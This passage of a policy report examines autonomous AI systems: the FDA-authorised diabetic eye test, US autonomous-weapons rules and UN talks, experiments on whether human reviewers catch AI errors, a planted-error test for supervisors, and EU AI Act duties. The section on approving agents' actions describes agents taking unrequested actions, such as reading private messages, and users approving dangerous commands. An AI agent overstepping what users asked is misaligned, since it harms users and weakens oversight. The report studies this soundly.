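Most medical AI advises a clinician. Software might mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, and a radiologist then decides whether the patient needs more tests. An autonomous device gives the diagnosis itself, and no doctor checks it before the patient hears the result.

What a medical device's maker has to prove depends on whether the device advises doctors or works autonomously. How well an advisory device works depends on the doctors who use it, so a good trial compares doctors' results with and without it. An autonomous device has to be accurate enough by itself. In the US, some advisory software doesn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medical regulator, if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, even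 if it only advises.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system it had allowed in any field of medicine. The system screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if it is not treated in time. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

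*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of software for detecting diabetic eye disease in 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. The researchers compared the software's results with those of an independent reading centre, whose experts used better photographs and three-dimensional scans that the software did not have. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%).

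Both figures exceeded the targets the researchers had set beforehand, 85% and 82.5%. But the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 91%, so it may be below the 85% target. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, and the company paid for the trial, so the independent reading centre is especially important.

The effect of these rates on patients depends on how common the disease is. If a clinic tests 1,000 people of whom 100 have more than mild disease, the software will refer about 87 of them and miss 13. It will also refer about 95 people who do not have it, so more than half of the referrals will be false alarms that send people to a specialist unnecessarily. The 13 missed patients may wait a year for another test. But many people with diabetes never have an annual eye examination, and without the software they may not be tested at all.

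The FDA authorised the system only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and clinics must use a specified camera. They should not use it on pregnant patients, whose disease can progress quickly, or on people who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss. If the company makes a change that could significantly affect safety or accuracy, it needs a new clearance, unless the FDA has already approved a plan for such changes. The FDA can also order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm.

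The company accepted liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed, and took out malpractice insurance. The policy of the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, is that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should do this. Without such a promise, a family doctor has little reason to use the system, since they cannot check a retinal diagnosis and would not want to pay for a wrong one. The promise does not cover a clinic that ignores the instructions by testing a pregnant patient. It also differs from the British motor insurance rule, because a patient who loses their sight still has to prove that the result was wrong and that earlier treatment would have helped.

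### Human judgment over weapons

The US military approves its own autonomous weapons. Its current published policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who can override them.

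The military must design all such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that says the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. The primer also explains that human judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then chooses its own targets. US policy therefore does not ban fully autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

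The approval a weapon needs depends on who selects the target. If an operator picks out a particular tank and fires a guided missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous and needs no special approval. If the operator sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because the directive does not count choosing a type of target as selecting a target. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military uses it.

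Officials must confirm that the weapon can finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator for instructions if it can't. The military must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. The weapon needs a new review if the military substantially changes its algorithms, mission, operating environment or targets.

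The senior review does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, where an operator would have no time to approve each shot. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to rewrite it (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. On 10 June, a Senate committee approved a bill that would put the review process into law. The bill would require a way for operators to stop an attack, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The House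 version left more to the department.

Developers can impose limits too, though the government may resist them. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

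### The UN decision

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. On 21 November 2026, after talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing rules, which experts have two years to draft. The parties did not agree on whether the rules will be binding (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

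An earlier draft would have gone further. In October a Peruvian ambassador proposed negotiating a treaty, with a text ready by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a text within a year. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. JURIST attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia (*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

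Supporters of a binding treaty argue that a machine may be unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and that perhaps nobody would be held responsible for its mistakes. The US government has argued that automated targeting could hit military targets more accurately and so kill fewer civilians. Both could be right about different weapons, since a system that shoots down missiles at sea is unlikely to hit a civilian, but one that targets armed men in a city might do so often. A treaty could allow the first and ban the second, but the parties have not yet agreed on the definition it would need.

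Non-binding rules could still influence how armies design and buy weapons, but an injured civilian could not enforce them. US law already bars most claims for harm caused by the military's combat activities, and Directive 3000.09 does not create a right to compensation.

### Comparing the three

| | Self-driving cars | Autonomous eye test | US autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the safety evidence | The company | The company, through a clinical trial | The military |
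| Who approves | A government department or state agency | The FDA | Senior defence officials |
| Benchmark | In Britain, a careful and competent human driver | An independent expert reading of each patient's eyes | The commander's intentions, the laws of war and an acceptable risk of hitting the wrong target |
| Limits on use | Roads and circumstances | Types of patient and camera | Missions, environments and targets |
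| How approval narrows or ends | The authority changes, suspends or withdraws it | A recall, or a new clearance after a major change | A new review after a substantial change |

In all three fields, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system provides most of the evidence. An independent authority approves cars and medical devices, but the Department of Defense approves weapons that it intends to use itself. Canadian departments similarly score their own software, though the stakes are far higher for weapons.

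The eye test has the clearest benchmark, because each patient either has the disease or does not, and 900 people were enough for a useful estimate. Showing that a car is as safe as a careful driver takes many millions of miles of driving, so regulators must approve cars before they know the death rate. For weapons, the directive rejects the lowest possible risk as its standard, since a weapon that never fired would meet it. The department therefore has to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

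Authorities can narrow an approval only if they learn about failures. Waymo's errors happened in public and one appeared in a widely shared video, so the DMV could act before anyone was hurt. A patient whom the eye test wrongly clears goes home reassured, and the mistake may not be discovered until their sight deteriorates. Finding such errors sooner would require specialists to re-examine a sample of the patients the software had cleared. When a weapon fails, the witnesses may be dead and the records secret, so the Senate committee's proposed database would be valuable even if only Congress could see it.

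## How to test whether human supervision works

Many rules for AI systems assume that a person will catch the system's mistakes. In Britain, the user of a self-driving car must take over after a transition demand, and in Canada, an official must make the final decision at Level III. An organisation can test its own supervisors by planting known errors in the work they review and counting how many they find. Experiments with older automation and current AI systems suggest that supervisors often miss a large share of errors.

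### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs time to examine the case, information from outside the system, the skill to judge the case and the authority to change the result. HMRC's temporary staff, who suspended payments without seeing payroll records, lacked that information.

Supervisors also need a reason to disagree with the AI system. Suppose an official can approve a benefit suspension with one click but has to write a page to reject it, and managers count how many files each official finishes. The official has full authority to reject the suspension but an incentive to approve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

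### Why people miss errors

Automation bias, which the EU AI Act's article on human oversight mentions by name, is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It causes errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice. A triage nurse makes an omission error if she overlooks a deteriorating patient because no alarm has sounded, and a commission error if she accepts the system's category 4 rating for a patient with crushing chest pain.

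Wrong suggestions from an AI can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic.

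Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to spot a mistake. The same review reports that Polish doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was withdrawn. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss like the Polish one. After adjustment for differences between patients, the results for the less experienced doctors were compatible with a fall to about 27%.

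Taking over suddenly is hard even for a skilled person, who has to notice the problem, work out what is happening and choose a response within seconds. In 2014, researchers combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. With more automation, people and machines together performed better while the system worked, but people performed worse when it failed and they had to continue by hand. The loss was greatest when the automation chose what to do as well as analysing information. Most participants were students, and the researchers could combine only rankings of the results, not the size of each effect. Still, the finding supports having staff choose some actions themselves if they may have to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies of partly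 automated cars found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, while others did not.

### What the older research concluded

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment software, but typically to detain people it had recommended releasing.

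Green argues that these policies fail to help, and that they also do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and shifting the blame for its errors to frontline staff. That conclusion may be too strong for some settings. Green's own review mentions an evaluation of child-welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that found staff overrode many of the software's errors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One likely reason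 is that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging which of its answers to reject.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and results varied widely between experiments. Many of the tasks also involved working with AI rather than supervising it. The older finding therefore holds on average, but it does not show whether a particular agency's reviewers are useful.

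### Reviewers of current AI systems

Training doctors to use AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

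In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, so the advice led to slightly more mistakes than it corrected. Under time pressure, they did not abandon correct judgements more often, but their errors were larger.

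Other recent results are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy item, the West Point participants had about 60% lower odds of following it than the public did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The mammogram experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on this finding, because its participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

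Evidence from everyday practice is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying the chatbot but does not show that they would have caught a serious error.

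Redesigning the review can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The ratings would not help with a mistake that all the models make.

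### Users approving agents' actions

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt asked for approval of a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

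An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding their approval to the check would have raised that share by less than one percentage point. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most approval prompts with the check, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The experiment did not measure how often the check blocked safe commands, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user.

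People without a software background did better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an agent that performed 18 everyday actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and about 6% of the necessary ones.

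Another group in Yan's experiment wrote rules beforehand for four types of action, such as spending money, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who had to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually said yes. Participants felt equally in control whichever method they used, so an organisation cannot rely on its supervisors' opinion of how well they are doing.

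Yan's participants may have caught so much more than Anthropic's because Yan described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. In Anthropic's test, one dangerous command appeared among many routine ones. Some of Yan's participants may also have been happy to approve a $12 travel insurance policy they had not asked for, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake.

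Giving people more information about what the agent did may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise an agent that used a web browser. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, the person and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Groups of 12 are too small to show that the display had no effect on accuracy, but the higher confidence is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to check again.

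### The moral crumple zone

When a supervisor misses an error, people may blame the supervisor for a failure that the system's designers made likely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

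A common example is the 2018 crash in Tempe in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had turned off emergency braking and, a few months before the crash, had cut the number of people supervising each car from two to one.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody at Uber faced criminal charges for the company's design or staffing decisions.

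Vasquez was partly to blame. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, concluded that the crash probably happened because Vasquez, the driver, was looking at a phone instead of the road. But it also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to guard against complacency. People are bad at watching alone for hours for a rare failure, and Uber could have known this from decades of research on automation.

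If a benefit agency knows that its reviewing officials catch only 20% of errors and changes nothing, it should not discipline one of them for missing an error.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of control in 2018 that does not require a person to be watching. They began from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many people had demanded "meaningful human control" without explaining what it was. Their definition has two conditions:

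- Tracking: the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The Uber car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the reason everyone involved had for wanting it to brake for a person in the road. The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez probably knew that a safety driver could be blamed for a crash, but may not have known how badly the software handled someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Some of Uber's engineers may have known this but not considered themselves responsible for each trip.

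HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions also failed the tracking condition. Although an official made each one, neither the official nor the software took payroll records into account before stopping a payment. It is also doubtful that the suspensions met the tracing condition, since no senior person was responsible for the whole programme.

One objection is that the definition does not settle whose reasons count when they conflict. For example, an agency wants to reduce fraud, while an eligible claimant wants an uninterrupted payment. Software could track the agency's reason very well while failing to respond to the claimant's. The definition also does not say how reliably a system must respond. An organisation can still measure one part of tracking by testing whether the system and its supervisor together respond to evidence that a decision is wrong.

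### The planted-error test

A benefit agency could run the test as follows:

1. Choose the pass mark beforehand. It should be at least the break-even catch rate, which was 39.5% in the earlier example, and higher for errors that could cause serious harm.
2. Create the errors from real past mistakes, such as a cancelled trip that looks like a departure. Use invented claimants or copies of closed files, so that nobody loses money.
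3. Mix the errors into the reviewers' ordinary work. Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not when.
4. Include decisions that the agency has already established are correct, and count how many the reviewers wrongly override.
5. Record the time spent on each file and which documents the reviewer opened.
6. Vary the workload by assigning reviewers at random to normal and busy days.
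7. Give some reviewers the same files without the software's recommendation.

The last step helps identify the cause of a low catch rate. If reviewers find 85% of errors without the recommendation and 60% with it, the recommendation is probably misleading them. If they find 60% either way, the cause is more likely to be the evidence on the screen, the time available or their training.

The more errors the agency plants, the more precisely it can estimate the reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 81%. That range includes the 39.5% break-even rate, so the agency cannot tell whether the review is worth having. If they catch 120 of 200, the rate is still 60%, but the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%, which is entirely above break-even.

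An average can hide a problem that appears only under pressure. Suppose that the 200 errors were divided equally between normal and busy days:

| | Normal days | Busy days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors planted | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 95% interval | 60–79% | 40–60% | 53–67% |

On busy days the reviewers may be barely above break-even, so the agency could limit the number of files per day even though they passed overall. These intervals are also calculated as if each planted error were a separate piece of evidence. If only four reviewers handled all 200, the results would depend heavily on them, and the true uncertainty would be greater.

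Measuring the rate of wrongful overrides takes a larger sample because they are rarer. If reviewers wrongly override 5 of 1,000 correct decisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. In the agency's example, the break-even catch rate could then be anywhere from about 23% to 72%.

The agency also has to decide how often to plant errors. If it plants them in 2% of files, it needs 10,000 files to plant 200 errors. At 5%, it needs only 4,000, but reviewers who keep finding errors may become more alert than usual. Spreading the test over several months is therefore better than finishing it in a week.

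A planted-error test measures only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If nobody at HMRC had known that the airline data included cancelled trips, a test would not have covered them. The agency therefore still needs staff to re-decide a random sample of real cases.

### Warning signs

Some signs of failing supervision show up in ordinary records, before any test:

- Reviewers agree with almost everything. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the commands are probably safe. A better sign is a rejection rate well below the software's known error rate. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers reject 0.5%, they cannot be catching more than a quarter of its errors.
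- Reviews take less time than reading the evidence would, as with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each payment request.
- Reviewers decide without opening the documents.
- Rejections become rarer later in the day or when the queue is long.
- Rejecting a recommendation takes more work than approving it, or requires a manager's permission.
- A few reviewers make nearly all the rejections.

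These are reasons to run the test sooner, but none of them proves that the supervision has failed. A reviewer might decide quickly because the case is simple.

### When supervision fails the test

The agency can first try to redesign the review. If the recommendation misleads people, officials could record their own view before seeing it, although the pathology experiment suggests that some would still abandon a correct judgement. If rejecting takes too much effort, the agency can make it as easy as approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that agents make it clearer what consequences an action would have and how reversible it is, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

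Asking people about fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This does not prove that they review plans better, since they may have more preferences about a plan. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results than those that did not, but other differences between the experiments could explain this. The agency should repeat the test after each redesign, because a redesign can raise reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy.

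If the redesign does not work, the agency can narrow the task. Reviewers might catch most errors about claimants with a UK employer, whose payroll records they can check, but few about self-employed claimants. The agency could then use the software only for the first group and have officials handle the second without it. It could also give each reviewer fewer files, or let the software restore payments but not suspend them.

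The remaining choice is to stop relying on the reviewer. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, the agency then has to return the decision to its staff or abandon the software. Where the law allows automation, the agency can replace the review with other safeguards, such as an automated check, a daily limit or advance notice to the claimant, but it should test these too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible only if those people catch far more than Anthropic's testers did.

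Green would require an agency to publish evidence that the proposed supervision works, and to obtain public approval, before it adopts an algorithm for important decisions. If officials would have to override the algorithm very often to make it safe, Green thinks the agency should improve it or not use it. These requirements would delay some useful systems, and a small agency may struggle to produce the evidence. But an agency that cannot test its reviewers should not count them as a safeguard when it decides how much the algorithm may do.

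## What developers and deployers must document, monitor and report

An agency that tests its reviewers learns how many errors they miss, but regulators and claimants find out only if the agency has to record and disclose the results. The EU's AI Act contains the fullest set of such duties. They cover "high-risk" systems, including many used to hire people, assess students, score credit or run critical infrastructure. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices.

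### A recruitment system under the AI Act

Suppose a software company sells a system that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A city council uses the scores to decide whom to interview for 40 office jobs. The company is the developer and the council is the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out what each must do.

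Some recruitment software is exempt from the high-risk rules because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, and scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling.

The developer's first task is risk management (Article 9), which means identifying the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when customers use the system as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. In recruitment, the obvious risk is discrimination. A system trained on past hiring decisions might give lower scores to people with career breaks, which would disadvantage more women than men. The developer must look for such biases in its data, reduce the risks and test the system against thresholds it set beforehand. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the developer makes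 the first judgement.

Before selling the system, the developer writes technical documentation showing that the system meets the requirements. The developer then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in a public EU database. The Act requires outside assessors for some biometric systems and products but not for recruitment systems, so the first outsider to read the full documentation may be a regulator investigating a complaint.

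The council receives instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that reduce it and the measures for human oversight. The instructions need to describe performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so a council that wants to know how the system treats older applicants should ask before it signs the contract.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The council's recruiter must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its scores, and stop it. The design must also help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still did worse when the advice contained errors. The Act does not expressly require anyone to measure how many wrong scores the recruiter catches.

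Under Article 26, the council must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must check that any data it controls suit the system's purpose, monitor the system and tell applicants that the system is being used. As a public authority, it must also register its use, and it may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

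Before first using the system, the council has to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27). The assessment describes how and how often the council will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm it could cause them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. Most private employers do not have this duty, so a supermarket chain using the same software would not need an assessment.

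| Duty | Who does it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Developer | Identified risks, measures taken and test results |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Developer | A file that it keeps available to regulators for 10 years |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | The developer builds the logging; whoever controls the logs keeps them | A record of events, kept for at least six months |
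| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Developer | A document for the deployer |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The developer designs it; the council assigns and supports the staff | The oversight measures, in the instructions |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Council | An assessment, with the results sent to the regulator |
| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | Developer, after the council alerts it | A report to the regulator |

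The retention periods could cause problems for applicants who sue. In France, a rejected applicant generally has five years to sue for discrimination. At the end of that time, the developer would still have the documents explaining how it built the system, but the council might have deleted the log of the applicant's score. The Act requires the council to keep logs for at least six months and for a period suited to the system's purpose, so the council should keep them for at least as long as applicants can bring a claim, if data protection law allows it.

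The logs may also leave out what the applicant needs. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the Act lists what logs must contain, including who verified each match. It has no such list for recruitment, so a log could record every score without recording whether the recruiter opened the application.

A deployer can also legally become a developer. If the council bought a general-purpose chatbot and used it to rank applicants, it would turn the chatbot into a high-risk system and take on the developer's duties. The original company would normally have to give the council information and technical access. But if the company had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to help, and the council could have to document a model it knew little about.

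### Reporting a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which would cover unlawful discrimination by a recruitment system. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what financial firms would have to report.

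Suppose the rules are in force and the council discovers on 3 May that the system has been unlawfully marking down applicants with foreign names. It must tell the developer immediately, then the regulator. The developer must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or probably did, and by 18 May at the latest. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which might apply if the same fault affected applicants in several countries.

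The developer then investigates and corrects the fault. Before it has told the regulator, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The regulator has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

This process depends on somebody noticing the pattern. An applicant sees one rejection and the developer may see no hiring results, so the council is best placed to compare results across groups. But if the council finds discrimination, it may be finding evidence against itself, which gives it a reason not to look hard. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for the comparison at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has reported an incident.

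### The case for and against the delay

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those in products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set the new dates. It is separate from the GDPR amendments that the EU is still negotiating.

According to the regulation, the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards for developers and the national authorities that would enforce the Act were not ready on time. Without the delay, a developer might have had to prove that its system was accurate enough before there was an agreed way to measure accuracy, then pay to repeat the work once the standards appeared. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026), published by the financial news service Risk.net, reported that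 banks were pleased.

The argument against the delay is that applicants will go without these protections for another 16 months. Many of the duties do not depend on technical standards. A council can tell applicants about the software, train its recruiters and keep logs without them. The delay also penalises developers who prepared on time, since competitors who did nothing can keep selling. A shorter delay, limited to the requirements that need standards, would probably have addressed most of the developers' complaint.

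The delay matters more because the duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. If the company sells one copy of its software in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design without meeting the requirements. Developers therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make a system fairer.

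The 2 August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities appears in the paragraph about systems already on the market. Those systems must comply by then even if nobody changes them, but a system first sold to a council in 2028 probably has to comply from the start. The law firm Cooley, however, lists 2030 as the deadline for public-sector systems in general.

Some duties have not been postponed. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and Article 22 of the GDPR still restricts solely automated rejections. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, advises organisations to keep preparing because risk management and documentation take a long time to set up.

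### What agents make harder

The AI Act's duties depend on the developer being able to describe what its system is for. This is realistic for software that scores job applications, but much harder for a general-purpose agent that can use a browser, send email and write code, because its users choose new tasks every day. The developer has to consider foreseeable misuse, including interactions with other AI systems, but it cannot test every combination of tools and instructions.

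The 2026 regulation does little about this. It lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies for which outside assessors can apply for approval, but a recruitment agent does not need an outside assessor.

Several agents may also contribute to one decision. Suppose the council's agent asks a company's agent to check an applicant's references. The second agent confuses her with someone of the same name and reports that a former employer dismissed her. The council's agent lowers her score, and a third agent sends the rejection. Each organisation's log could show that its own agent worked normally. To find the mistake, an investigator would have to combine all three logs, which is difficult if they have no common reference number.

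Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI came out in January 2026. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI* lists four parts:

- Organisations should choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
- They should make people meaningfully accountable by defining significant points at which a person must approve what the agent does.
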